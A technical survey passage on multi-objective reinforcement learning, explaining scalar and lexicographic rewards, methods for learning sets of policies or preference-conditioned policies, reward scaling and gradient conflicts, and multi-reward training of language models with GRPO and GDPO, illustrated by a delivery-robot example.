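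This is consistent with Skalse and Abate, who require the single-reward problem to have the same states as the original. It also partly supports Silver and colleagues on risk-averse utilities. They define an agent as a system that chooses each action using its whole history, and they allow the environment to depend on history too. A single reward can then express a preference for a guaranteed 5 over a gamble on 11, which it generally can't do if the reward is Markovian and the states are the original ones.

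The memory and computation needed depend on how much of the past matters. In the worst case, the agent or whoever supplies the reward needs a complete record of the past, which Bowling and colleagues note may be more than either can compute. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) requires only the running total of each reward, but these totals still enlarge the state space. Although the agent maximises a single number, it must keep observing the separate rewards after training to choose its actions.

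Under scalarised expected returns (SER), a single reward can still fail to express the owner's goals even when the state includes the day's totals. An owner who judges by the smaller of the two averages violates independence, one of the four axioms that even a history-based reward requires. Extending the episode to a year would help, but the robot would then have to carry its totals from one day to the next.

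### Lexicographic rewards without continuity

Another response is to drop the continuity axiom. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that people who satisfy the other axioms (completeness, transitivity and independence) still act as if they were maximising expected utility, but the utility may be a vector whose entries are in strict order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to decisions made over time.

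They add an axiom called *memorylessness*: either past events don't affect preferences about the future, or an event has ended the episode and nothing afterwards matters. The utility of an event $e$ followed by a sequence $\tau$ is then

$$\mathbf{u}(e \cdot \tau) = \mathbf{r}(e) + \Gamma(e)\,\mathbf{u}(\tau).$$

This is like the ordinary formula, except that the reward is a vector and the discount factor is a matrix $\Gamma(e)$. The matrix has zeros above its diagonal, so high-priority entries can influence lower-priority ones, but not the reverse.

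Hausner's theorem does not specify how many entries the vector needs. Shakerinava and colleagues describe a case where two are enough. Their *Safety First* axiom singles out one outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. That outcome has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has utility (0, $x$), where $x$ is its ordinary utility. The first entry of a gamble's average utility is then minus the probability of the bad outcome.

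For an event that doesn't end the episode, the two entries become

$$u_1(e\cdot\tau) = u_1(\tau), \qquad u_2(e\cdot\tau) = \big(1+u_1(\tau)\big)\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau).$$

Suppose the courier makes a delivery worth 1, and the rest of its day has utility (−0.1, 4), where −0.1 represents a 10% chance of disaster. With $\gamma(e) = 1$, the total utility is (−0.1, 0.9 × 1 + 4) = (−0.1, 4.9). The delivery adds only 0.9 because the second entry excludes anything the courier earns on days that end in disaster.

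As in ordinary reinforcement learning, lexicographic problems have a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting point, provided the diagonal entries of $\Gamma$ are below 1. With constraints on averages, the best policy may have to be random and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this difference to the independence axiom, which lexicographic preferences satisfy and constraints do not.

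The result supports Vamplew and colleagues' claim that some goals need a vector, but a single reward may still be enough for a known problem. Suppose a robot chooses from a fixed list of policies. Any two policies have either the same chance of disaster or chances at least one percentage point apart, and their other returns differ by at most 10. A penalty of more than 1,000 for a disaster then ranks the policies in the same order as giving strict priority to avoiding disaster. The penalty stops working if someone adds policies with smaller differences in risk. Shakerinava and colleagues also accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

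They also accept that few practical problems involve objectives that nobody would trade off. If the courier's owner would not accept any risk of collision for the sake of other goals, and every trip carried some risk, the robot would never leave its dock.

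## Learning many policies, or one that takes weights as input

When nobody knows the weights until after training, the designer needs a good policy for any weights that might come up. The obvious method is to train one policy for each point on a grid of weights. In the original courier example, 11 evenly spaced weights would produce B five times and A five times, and the run at 0.5 would repeat one of them. Shi, Agapitos and colleagues (2024) point out in *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that a grid needs small steps to find a good set of policies. A coarse grid can skip a policy that is best only for a narrow range of weights. But with small steps, the number of training runs grows quickly as objectives are added. Steps of 0.1 give 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

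### Optimistic linear support

*Optimistic linear support* uses the results so far to choose the next weight. Roijers and colleagues explain that a policy's weighted score forms a straight line when plotted against the weight. Taking the highest line at each weight gives a convex surface made of straight pieces. The algorithm trains only at the *corner weights*, where two pieces meet.

Suppose a more versatile courier has five policies: A (10, 0), B (0, 10), E (7, 6), F (9, 3) and G (3, 8). None dominates another, and the algorithm doesn't know their values in advance. It starts with the two extreme weights and finds A and B, whose lines cross at a weight of 0.5 on deliveries, where both score 5. Since A and B are the best policies at the extreme weights, no policy can exceed ten deliveries or ten units of energy. No policy can therefore score more than 10 at the crossing, so the possible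 gain there is 5.

Training at 0.5 finds E, which scores 6.5. This creates two new corners, at 0.364 between B and E and at 0.667 between E and A. It also shows that no policy's deliveries and energy can add up to more than 13, which tightens the upper bounds. At 0.364, the best outcome the bounds allow is (3, 10), which would score 7.45. The possible gain is 1.09 there and 1.00 at the other corner, so the algorithm tries 0.364 first.

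| Run | Weight on deliveries | Best score so far | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | none | A |
| 2 | 0 | none | none | B |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | E, scoring 6.5 |
| 4 | 0.364 | 6.36 | 7.45 | nothing better |
| 5 | 0.667 | 6.67 | 7.67 | F, scoring 7 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 7.75 | nothing better |
| 7 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 6.8 | nothing better |

The search ends when no untested corner remains. Between neighbouring corners, the best score found so far is a straight line. The true best score is convex and meets this line at both ends, so it cannot rise above it. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) proves more generally that the weights that favour an outcome form a convex region and that solving the problem at the region's extreme points misses nothing.

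An 11-point grid would have found the same four policies, but with four more runs, and it could not have shown that the set was complete. An owner who would accept a loss of 0.25 could stop after run 5. These guarantees assume that every run finds the best policy for its weight, but runs that train neural networks often don't. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses a deep-learning version of the method, which also tests the extreme weights first and then ranks corners by their distance from an optimistic bound.

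The method never finds G, although G is on the Pareto front, because it lies behind the line from B to E. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) notes that the method finds only the vertices of the front and gives no way to construct the rest from them. Finding the vertices also becomes harder as objectives are added. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan considered it intractable for more than three objectives in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019).

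### Pareto Q-learning

*Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) calls methods that repeat training with different settings *outer-loop* methods. *Inner-loop* methods learn several policies in a single run. An early example is Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) introduced in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*. Unlike optimistic linear support, Pareto Q-learning can find policies like G.

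Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each state and action, while Pareto Q-learning stores a set of vectors, one for each worthwhile way of continuing. It builds on a planning equation from White (1982):

$$Q_{\text{set}}(s,a) = \mathbf{R}(s,a) \oplus \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{ND}(s')$$

Here $V^{ND}(s')$ is the set of non-dominated vectors across all actions in the next state, and $\oplus$ adds the immediate reward to every vector in the set.

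This solves the courier's problem with the busy morning. That morning is worth (6, 0), and the afternoon after it could add (3, 3) or (0, 7). Chebyshev scoring of single actions led the robot to reject the busy morning for a mixed round worth (5, 5). Pareto Q-learning keeps both afternoons, so the busy morning's set is {(9, 3), (6, 7)}, and (6, 7) eliminates the mixed round. The algorithm stores the immediate reward separately from the future vectors, so if the owner picks (6, 7), the robot can subtract the morning's (6, 0) and choose the afternoon worth (0, 7).

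During training, the agent also has to decide which sets look promising. Van Moffaert and Nowé propose comparing them by hypervolume, by how many undominated vectors each contains, or by whether each contains any.

The main problem is memory. In White's one-state example, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the first two actions alone give 2²⁰ possible sequences after 20 steps, or about a million. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these sequences all have different returns but the same total across the two objectives, so none dominates another and the algorithm has to store every return. Without discounting, the order of actions would not matter, and even with the third action there would be only 41 undominated returns. Random transitions add to the problem, because the algorithm must combine every vector from one possible next state with every vector from the others.

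*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) extends Pareto Q-learning to distributions of returns. It prunes the resulting sets to limit running time and memory and to leave the user with a manageable number of choices.

### One network for all weights

A *preference-conditioned policy* is a single network that takes both the state and the weights as input. The user can enter new weights after training, and the behaviour should change to match. Similar weights often require similar behaviour, which separate policies would each have to learn from scratch.

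Many present methods build on the envelope Q-learning of Yang and colleagues. Their network estimates a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$, the return on each objective if the agent takes action $a$ and then acts on weights $\mathbf{w}$. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards

$$\mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a,\,\mathbf{w}'}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a,\mathbf{w}').$$

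An earlier method, the scalarised update, searches only over actions and keeps $\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w}$. The envelope update also searches over $\mathbf{w}'$, using the current weights $\mathbf{w}$ to score what the network has learned for other weights.

Suppose training has led the network to predict (0, 10) when the weight on deliveries is 0.8 and (10, 0) when it is 0.2. Each outcome would score higher under the other weight. At 0.8, the scalarised update uses only (0, 10), which scores 2. The envelope update uses (10, 0) instead because it scores 8, so a policy discovered under one set of weights immediately helps another.

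In practice, the algorithm stores past steps and pairs each batch with a random sample of weights. It can reuse a step with any weights because the reward vector doesn't depend on them. It searches for $\mathbf{w}^*$ only within the sample. Training first reduces the error in the whole vector, then gradually shifts to reducing the error in the weighted score. Yang and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates converge to the best score for every set of weights, but the proof doesn't cover a neural network that searches a small sample.

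One test used a binary tree with a fruit at each of its 64 leaves. Each fruit contains different amounts of six nutrients and is the best choice for some weighting of the nutrients. The measure was an F1 score, which is high only if the agent finds most of the optimal fruits and few others. The envelope method scored 0.987 and the scalarised update 0.914. Both did worse with 128 leaves.

The trained network can also help when the user can't state any weights but can score the results. Yang and colleagues kept the network fixed and searched for the weights that earned the highest score. After 15 episodes on a tree that rewarded only protein, the search put 96% of the weight on protein. It was less reliable in the video game Super Mario Bros., which had five objectives. After 100 episodes, the largest weight was on the correct objective in only three of five variants, although Yang and colleagues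 describe the inferred weights as well aligned.

### Reusing old policies

Separately trained policies can also be used with new weights. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Barreto and colleagues' 2017 work on *successor features*. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted totals of chosen features that the agent expects to collect by following it. If those features are the rewards, the successor features are the policy's vector of action values, $\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s,a)$, and taking their dot product with new weights gives the policy's value under those weights without further training.

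*Generalised policy improvement* then combines several old policies. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest score, assuming that it will follow whichever old policy is best from then on:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

Suppose the courier can drive in the morning for (5, 0) or park for (0, 2), and can drive in the afternoon for (2, 0) or park for (0, 5). A policy trained only on deliveries will drive all day and get (7, 0), and one trained only on energy will park all day and get (0, 7). With equal weights, both policies score 3.5.

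At these weights, driving in the morning and then following the energy policy would give (5, 5), a score of 5. No other combination scores more than 3.5. The robot therefore drives in the morning, compares its options again at noon and parks. It earns the best possible result, although neither old policy behaves this way.

The guarantee is weaker than this example suggests. The new policy is never worse than the best of the old ones, but it may miss a plan whose reward comes only after several actions that none of the old policies would take.

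*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) uses the same calculation to choose the next corner weight to train on. Its method, GPI-LS, ranks corners by the gain that the old policies can already achieve, which is 1.5 at equal weights in the example. Optimistic linear support instead ranks them by how much a new policy might gain. The number of possible corners is finite, so GPI-LS ends with a convex coverage set if each run finds an optimal policy.

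Chouaki and colleagues train one policy under ESR for each nonlinear utility function in a list supplied by the designer, reusing the same recorded steps for all of them. Their algorithm learns the full distribution of returns and adds the rewards collected so far before applying each function. It stores a probability for every combination of returns, so memory use grows quickly with the number of objectives. With 51 possible values per objective, there are 2,601 combinations for two objectives and about 345 million for five.

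### Expected utility and what hypervolume hides

A good set of policies is useful only if the user gets the right one. For weighted sums, the expected utility measure is

$$EU(\mathcal{S}) = E_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ varies over the possible users. If all weights are equally likely, A and B together score 7.5. Adding a policy worth (6, 6) raises this to 7.6, but adding C changes nothing, even if the real owner wants balance every day.

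The measure is also calculated as if each user receives the best policy for their weights. Suppose a faulty network runs B for users who prefer deliveries and A for users who prefer energy. The set still contains A and B, so its expected utility is still 7.5 and its hypervolume is unchanged, but users receive an average score of 2.5. A simple remedy is to average the scores of the policies the network actually runs for each weight, as Yang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues do.

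de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, go further and test whether a higher weight on an objective brings a higher return on it. They call this *controllability* and measure it for each objective with Spearman's rank correlation. The result is 1 if weights and returns rank the runs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

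One study compared a preference-conditioned agent with two agents that received no weights, one of which was an ordinary single-reward agent. The three test games included a team battle game (MOBA). The researchers trained 30 agents per method in each game, kept the best run and evaluated it with 30 evenly spaced sets of weights.

| Game | Hypervolume, ordinary / conditioned | Expected utility, ordinary / conditioned | Rank correlations for the conditioned agent |
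|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.33 / 0.37 | 2.31 / 1.69 | deaths 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 / 1.02 | 1.99 / 1.97 | food −0.16, corpses −0.66, deaths 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13 / 0.43 | 5.68 / 5.82 | combos 0.87, drops 0.73, rotations 0.70 |

In two of the three games, the ordinary agent scored higher on hypervolume and expected utility, although its user could not control it. The conditioned agent responded well to changes in the weights in Tetris. In Snake, raising the weight on corpses tended to lower the return from them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that a flaw in the reward design caused this.

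A correlation below 1 doesn't prove that an agent fails to follow its weights. The original courier should switch from B to A at a weight of 0.5, but this optimal behaviour has a correlation of only about 0.87 because many of the returns are tied. With three objectives, raising one weight also lowers at least one other, which can affect the correlation. The measure is most useful for finding objectives that need a closer look, such as towers in the MOBA.

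### Unfamiliar environments

An agent that follows its weights in the environment where it learned may not do so in others. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* tested eight algorithms in six groups of environments, with five training runs each. The researchers changed features such as friction, wind or the layout of a maze after every training episode. They compared the hypervolume of each agent's policies with that of the best known front for each test environment, so a perfect agent would score 1.

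The best algorithm scored 0.66 at landing a simulated spacecraft, 0.37 in mazes with lava and 0.07 in Super Mario Bros. On the three simulated robots, the best scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.56. The researchers also kept one Mario stage out of training. Scores on that stage were close to zero, although it combined visual features of other stages. The researchers take this as evidence that the agents had memorised the training stages.

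A low score here can hide useful policies, because the reference point is the worst value of each objective on the best known front, so extreme policies count for little. On the courier's front of A, B and C, an agent that found only C would score 1, while an agent that found both A and B would score 0. But the heatmaps from one maze suggest a real failure. The agent trained on many mazes wandered at random, while an agent trained only on that maze took optimal routes.

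The study also found that learning several objectives can help a user who cares about only one fixed reward. On a simulated hopping robot, the best policy from several of the multi-objective algorithms earned more of that reward than an agent trained on it directly. The successful weights differed between environments. One algorithm's best run put 84% of the weight on speed in the default environment but only 52% on a slippery floor, where staying upright mattered more. The study gave the ordinary agent as many attempts as there were policies to choose from, but it still selected the best policy after seeing the results in each test environment. A robot in use would need to recognise the slippery floor and choose the weights itself.

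### Learning without fixing the rewards

Chen and colleagues adapt a method that learns about an environment before anyone specifies a reward. Their algorithm, MORL-FB, trains two networks. Roughly, the forward network $\mathbf{F}$ predicts where the agent will go, and the backward network $\mathbf{B}$ describes the places it can reach. To enter a reward function $R$, the algorithm averages over recorded steps:

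$$\mathbf{z} = E\big[\mathbf{B}(s,a)\,R(s,a)\big], \qquad Q(s,a,\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{z}$$

The policy then takes the vector $\mathbf{z}$ as input instead of the weights. For a weighted sum, $R$ is $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{R}$. A user can add a new objective after training, without retraining the networks, by calculating its reward for the recorded steps.

The original reward-free method did poorly on multi-objective tasks because it spent too much time on behaviour that no user wanted. Chen and colleagues therefore use the known rewards to guide exploration, and compute $\mathbf{z}$ from small random batches so that the agent still practises some varied behaviour. They also add a training term based on the observed reward vectors. MORL-FB thus uses rewards in training, although it is based on a reward-free method.

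Chen and colleagues trained every method for 3 million steps on simulated robots with up to five objectives, using five runs per task. MORL-FB had the best or nearly the best hypervolume and average utility on every task. The methods differed more when the agents trained on only a few sets of weights, which either put all the weight on one objective or weighted all objectives equally. The two strongest competitors then did clearly worse, while MORL-FB's performance fell only a little. MORL-FB also transferred from a hopping robot with two objectives to versions with three and four. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs better exploration where rewards are rare.

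### When the best policy changes abruptly

A single network has a harder task when a small change in the weights calls for completely different behaviour, as when the courier switches from B to A. Shi and colleagues divide the range of weights into regions and train a separate conditioned policy for each. Their algorithm chooses which weights to train on next by predicting how much each choice would add to the hypervolume, with a bonus for uncertain predictions.

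Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, instead let the policies' results determine the division. They first measure how differently the required policies behave. If $d_k(s,a)$ is how often policy $k$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at a given time step, and $\bar d$ is the average over all $K$ policies, the *objective conflict coefficient* is

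$$\Gamma = \max_k \Big(\sum_{s,a} \frac{d_k(s,a)^2}{\bar d(s,a)} - 1\Big),$$

taken at the time step where it is largest. It is 0 if all the policies behave identically and $K-1$ if they have nothing in common. For A and B it would be at most 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total utility lost while learning grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{(1+\Gamma)\,T}$ over $T$ episodes, apart from a logarithmic factor.

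Their algorithm keeps a small group of policies. It estimates how well each would score on every recorded run, assigns the run to the policy with the highest score, and trains each policy only on its own runs. In a test with two goals, moving the goals apart raised $\Gamma$ from 0 to 0.74 and then to 1, and routing reduced lost utility by 0, 5.8 and 36.0 respectively.

They also compared how many solutions different methods found in the Deep Sea Treasure and fruit tree environments. One comparison method trained a group of policies but assigned the runs at random.

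| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Fruit tree |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto Q-learning | 8.3 | 34 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 1 | 30 |
| Group with random assignment | 8 | 54.7 |
| Group with routing | 10 | 64 |

Routing found the most solutions in both tasks, but the group with random assignment came fairly close, so much of the advantage over envelope Q-learning seems to come from having several policies rather than from assigning the runs well. The envelope method did far worse here than in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so its results probably depend heavily on the implementation and the amount of training.

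Routing had a higher hypervolume than GPI-LS on the robots. Its gains were smaller when Zhang and colleagues trained language models on human feedback. On one dataset, hypervolume rose from 0.51 to 0.54 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.35 for another.

### How a user picks a policy

A preference-conditioned policy takes the user's weights as input and acts according to them. Unless the weights are real prices, they predict the outcome poorly, so it is safer to run the policy at several weight settings and show the user the returns it achieves at each.

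*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) offers another option, PCN, which Michailidis and colleagues tested on transport lines. This network takes a desired return as input instead of weights, so the courier's owner could ask for (4, 4). It therefore has to learn the whole Pareto front.

When there are many policies, a list of their returns may not be enough to choose from. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes two earlier approaches that can help. One scores how far each policy's results are from the user's stated preferences. The other summarises the policies by their returns and behaviour, showing what each one does in important situations. This can reveal differences that aren't visible in the returns. For example, two courier policies may have equal returns even though only one drives past a school.

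TREX explains the behaviour behind a trade-off. It records an agent at given weights, cuts the recordings into segments of 20 steps and groups similar ones. It then trains one policy on all the recordings, and further policies on the recordings with one group left out. Suppose removing a running robot's long leaps lowers its speed by 20% and raises its energy savings by 10%. With equal weights, the leaps get a score of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. If removing them lowered both by 20%, the score would be 0, because the leaps would help both objectives equally. The explanation describes policies trained to imitate the agent, so it is only as accurate as the imitation. Rajapakse and colleagues tested TREX on three simulated robots, so it remains unclear how much it would help people choose.

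## Reward scale and conflicting gradients during training

A user can only choose among the policies that training produces. Even with a weighted sum and fixed weights, those policies depend on the units of each reward and on where in its calculations the algorithm combines the rewards.

Most of the algorithms below learn from *advantages*. The advantage of an action is the average return after taking it, minus the policy's average return from the same state. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the basic update from the goal of maximising the expected return $J$:

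$$\nabla J = E\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage at step $t$ and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used version, also limits each update by *clipping* the objective. Once an action's probability has moved in the favoured direction by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, moving it further doesn't improve the objective.

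### Four points at which to combine

An algorithm can apply the weights at four points:

- *Reward*: it adds up the weighted rewards and learns a single value estimate, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
- *Value estimate*: it learns a separate value for each objective and adds up the weighted values.
- *Advantage*: it calculates an advantage for each objective, often rescales them, and then adds them up.
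- *Gradient*: it calculates a separate update for each objective and combines the updates.

If every step were linear and exact, all four would give the same update. In practice, learned values contain errors, and rescaling and clipping are nonlinear. For a humanoid robot with adjustable styles of movement, *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) varies how late the objectives are combined while keeping the rewards and network design the same.

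Estimating value separately for each objective can help even if the weights and the rest of the algorithm stay the same. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated humanoid to run fast with little effort. Agents with a single value estimate reached a hypervolume of 2.2 million, and agents with one estimate per objective reached 26 million. Both could run about equally well, but those with a single estimate received twice the penalty for effort.

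### From metres to centimetres

Suppose a robot earns one reward for distance and another for energy saved. Each second, running covers 3 metres and saves 1 unit of energy, while walking covers 1 metre and saves 4 units. With a weight of 0.5 on each reward, running scores 2 and walking scores 2.5, so the robot should walk. If an engineer records the distance in centimetres and keeps the same weights, running scores 150.5 and walking scores 52, so the robot should run.

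Dividing the weight on distance by 100 fixes this. The right factor is harder to find when one reward is for completing a task and the other penalizes motor effort.

A common remedy is to *normalise* each reward by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$, a measure of how much it varies. Switching to centimetres multiplies both the reward and $\sigma_k$ by 100, so the change cancels out. But the weights no longer mean the same thing:

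$$\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k - \bar r_k}{\sigma_k} = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\,r_k - \text{constant}$$

Dividing each reward by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$ changes its effective weight from $w_k$ to $w_k/\sigma_k$. If a robot's rewards have standard deviations of 1 metre for distance and 0.1 units for energy, equal weights make one unit of energy worth ten metres. If the robot later learns to save energy more consistently and the standard deviation for energy falls to 0.01, one unit becomes worth 100 metres, although nobody has changed the weights.

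### Limits instead of weights

Abdolmaleki and colleagues' algorithm, MO-MPO, replaces weights with a limit on how far each objective may move the policy. In each round, it calculates how the action probabilities would change if only objective $k$ mattered:

$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q_k(s,a)/\eta_k\big)$$

Here $Q_k$ is the action value for objective $k$. The algorithm measures the change by the *KL divergence*, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more, and chooses $\eta_k$ to keep the change within a limit $\epsilon_k$. It then fits one new policy to the $q_k$ of all the objectives.

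Suppose the robot is equally likely to run or walk, and the values for distance, in metres, are 3 for running and 1 for walking. A limit of 0.005 gives an $\eta$ of about 10 and raises the probability of running to 0.55. If distance is measured in centimetres instead, the values are 300 and 100 and $\eta$ is about 1,000, but the probability is still 0.55.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the effect of reward scale on a choice between three actions. Two were each best for one of two objectives, and the third was a compromise. When the rewards were on comparable scales, a weighted-sum agent and MO-MPO both chose the action that fitted the stated preference. When the researchers multiplied the first reward by 20, the weighted-sum agent favoured the first objective even with 90% of the weight on the second, while MO-MPO's choices did not change.

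On the humanoid, MO-MPO's hypervolume was 18% higher than the weighted sum's. It was more than 2.6 times as high when the researchers multiplied the effort penalty by ten, because the weighted-sum agents no longer ran well. In a motion-imitation task whose objectives mostly agreed, the weighted sum had the higher hypervolume.

A limit controls an objective's influence on each update, but it doesn't specify how much of one objective to trade for another. An objective with little left to gain can still have as much influence as its limit allows. For example, if running and walking had values of 3.01 and 3, $\eta$ would shrink until the probability of running reached 0.55 again. Finding a range of trade-offs also takes many training runs with different limits.

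### When gradients conflict

Two objectives conflict during training when their gradients point more than 90° apart, since following one then makes the other worse. Suppose a network has only two parameters. The gradient for the robot's task is $\mathbf{g}_1 = (2, 0)$ and the gradient for saving energy is $\mathbf{g}_2 = (-1, 1)$. The angle between them is 135°. *Projection* removes the part of $\mathbf{g}_2$ that opposes $\mathbf{g}_1$:

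$$\mathbf{g}_2 \leftarrow \mathbf{g}_2 - \frac{\mathbf{g}_1\cdot\mathbf{g}_2}{\lVert\mathbf{g}_1\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{g}_1 = (-1, 1) + 0.5\,(2, 0) = (0, 1)$$

An earlier method, PCGrad, projects both gradients in this way. An algorithm can instead project only the gradient of the less important objective. The dot product of the update with each original gradient shows how much a small step would improve that objective.

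| Method | Update | Effect on task | Effect on energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Project both, then add | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| Project only the energy gradient, then add | (2, 1) | 4 | −1 |

Projecting only the energy gradient protects the task, but the task gradient still contains a part that harms energy.

Projection can also change where training ends. At the best policy for a weighted sum of two objectives, the weighted gradients point in exactly opposite directions and cancel. Projecting only the energy gradient would reduce it to zero there, so the task gradient would keep moving the policy. Over time, training would resemble strict priority for the task more than a weighted sum. Projecting both gradients would reduce both to zero wherever they point in exactly opposite directions, so training could also stop at a policy with a worse weighted sum.

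### GCR-PPO

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) apply this to robots in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*. They divide the rewards into task terms, such as reaching a goal, and regularisers, such as penalties on motor effort. Their algorithm, GCR-PPO, calculates a separate advantage and gradient for each term. When a regulariser conflicts with a task term, the algorithm projects only the regulariser's gradient. When two terms of the same kind conflict, it projects both gradients. It divides all the advantages by the same number, which preserves the designer's weights but also any mistake in the units.

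Across 15 tasks, GCR-PPO scored 9.5% higher than standard PPO on average. This figure depends heavily on a humanoid running task that Munn and colleagues designed, where the gain was 79.7%. On the 13 standard tasks, the average gain was 4.6% and the median was only 1%. GCR-PPO scored higher on ten of them, but the difference was statistically significant on only four, and on one other task it was significantly worse.

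The gains were larger where more pairs of gradients conflicted, as expected from the method's rationale. Priorities made little difference on the standard tasks, where projecting every conflict symmetrically gave an average gain of 4.8%. On the two custom tasks, the symmetric version did 17% worse than PPO, while the version with priorities did 41% better. Projection lengthened training by up to 54% on tasks with many reward terms.

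### Applying the weights after clipping

D3PO, the algorithm in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trains one preference-conditioned policy. It clips each objective's update separately before applying the weights, and it doesn't project gradients.

Suppose an action has an advantage of 2 for speed and −1 for energy, each weighted by 0.5. The combined advantage is 0.5, so the action should become more likely. While its probability stays within 20% of the old value, early and late weighting give the same update. They differ if updates from other actions push its probability to 1.3 times the old value. With early weighting, PPO clips the combined term, so this action no longer affects the update. With late weighting, PPO clips only the speed term, so the energy term pushes the probability back down.

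The paper reports that the objectives' gradients conflicted in 36–53% of training steps and that early weighting removed 60–65% of the advantages' total size. In the example, advantages with a combined weighted size of 1.5 shrink to 0.5. An action that helps speed but harms energy is worth less to someone who wants both, so this cancellation doesn't necessarily lose useful information. Late weighting cancels the same amount unless clipping or normalisation changes the result.

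D3PO nevertheless had the highest hypervolume on all six continuous control tasks. Its hypervolume ranged from about 12% higher than the best competitor's on a hopping robot with two objectives to more than three times as high on a four-legged robot with three. Part of this lead came from another addition, a training term that makes behaviour differ in proportion to the difference between weights. Removing either this term or late weighting worsened the results and left only one solution on the humanoid. D3PO also normalises each objective's advantages, so its weights don't apply to the original units. It still uses a weighted sum, so it can't find the courier's policy C.

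### Training language models on several rewards

Developers often train language models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correct answers, proper formatting and brevity. In an early example, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) trained separate models to score text on about a dozen principles, including factuality and toxicity. Combining these scores worked better than using one overall score, but how the scores were combined, whether by weighted sum, minimum, Nash welfare or another function, made no measurable difference.

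Many recent systems use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same question and adds up each answer's rewards. An answer's advantage is its total minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that adding the rewards and then normalising the total within a group of answers can hide differences between groups. Suppose a group has two answers and there are two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the other answer the same score whether it earns one reward or both. Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding the results, which keeps these two cases distinct.

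| What the answers earn | Totals | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages in GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and one reward | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Nothing, and both rewards | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

Under GRPO, an answer that earns both rewards gets no more credit than an answer that earns only one, while under GDPO it gets twice as much. GDPO then normalises the advantages again over the whole batch of questions, which preserves this difference.

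Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also separates the two cases in the table, but the model trained that way never learned the format.

They also trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from the AIME competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model began with 29.8% accuracy and exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its answers. GRPO cut overlong answers to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. GDPO cut them to 6.5% and left accuracy nearly unchanged at 29.4%.

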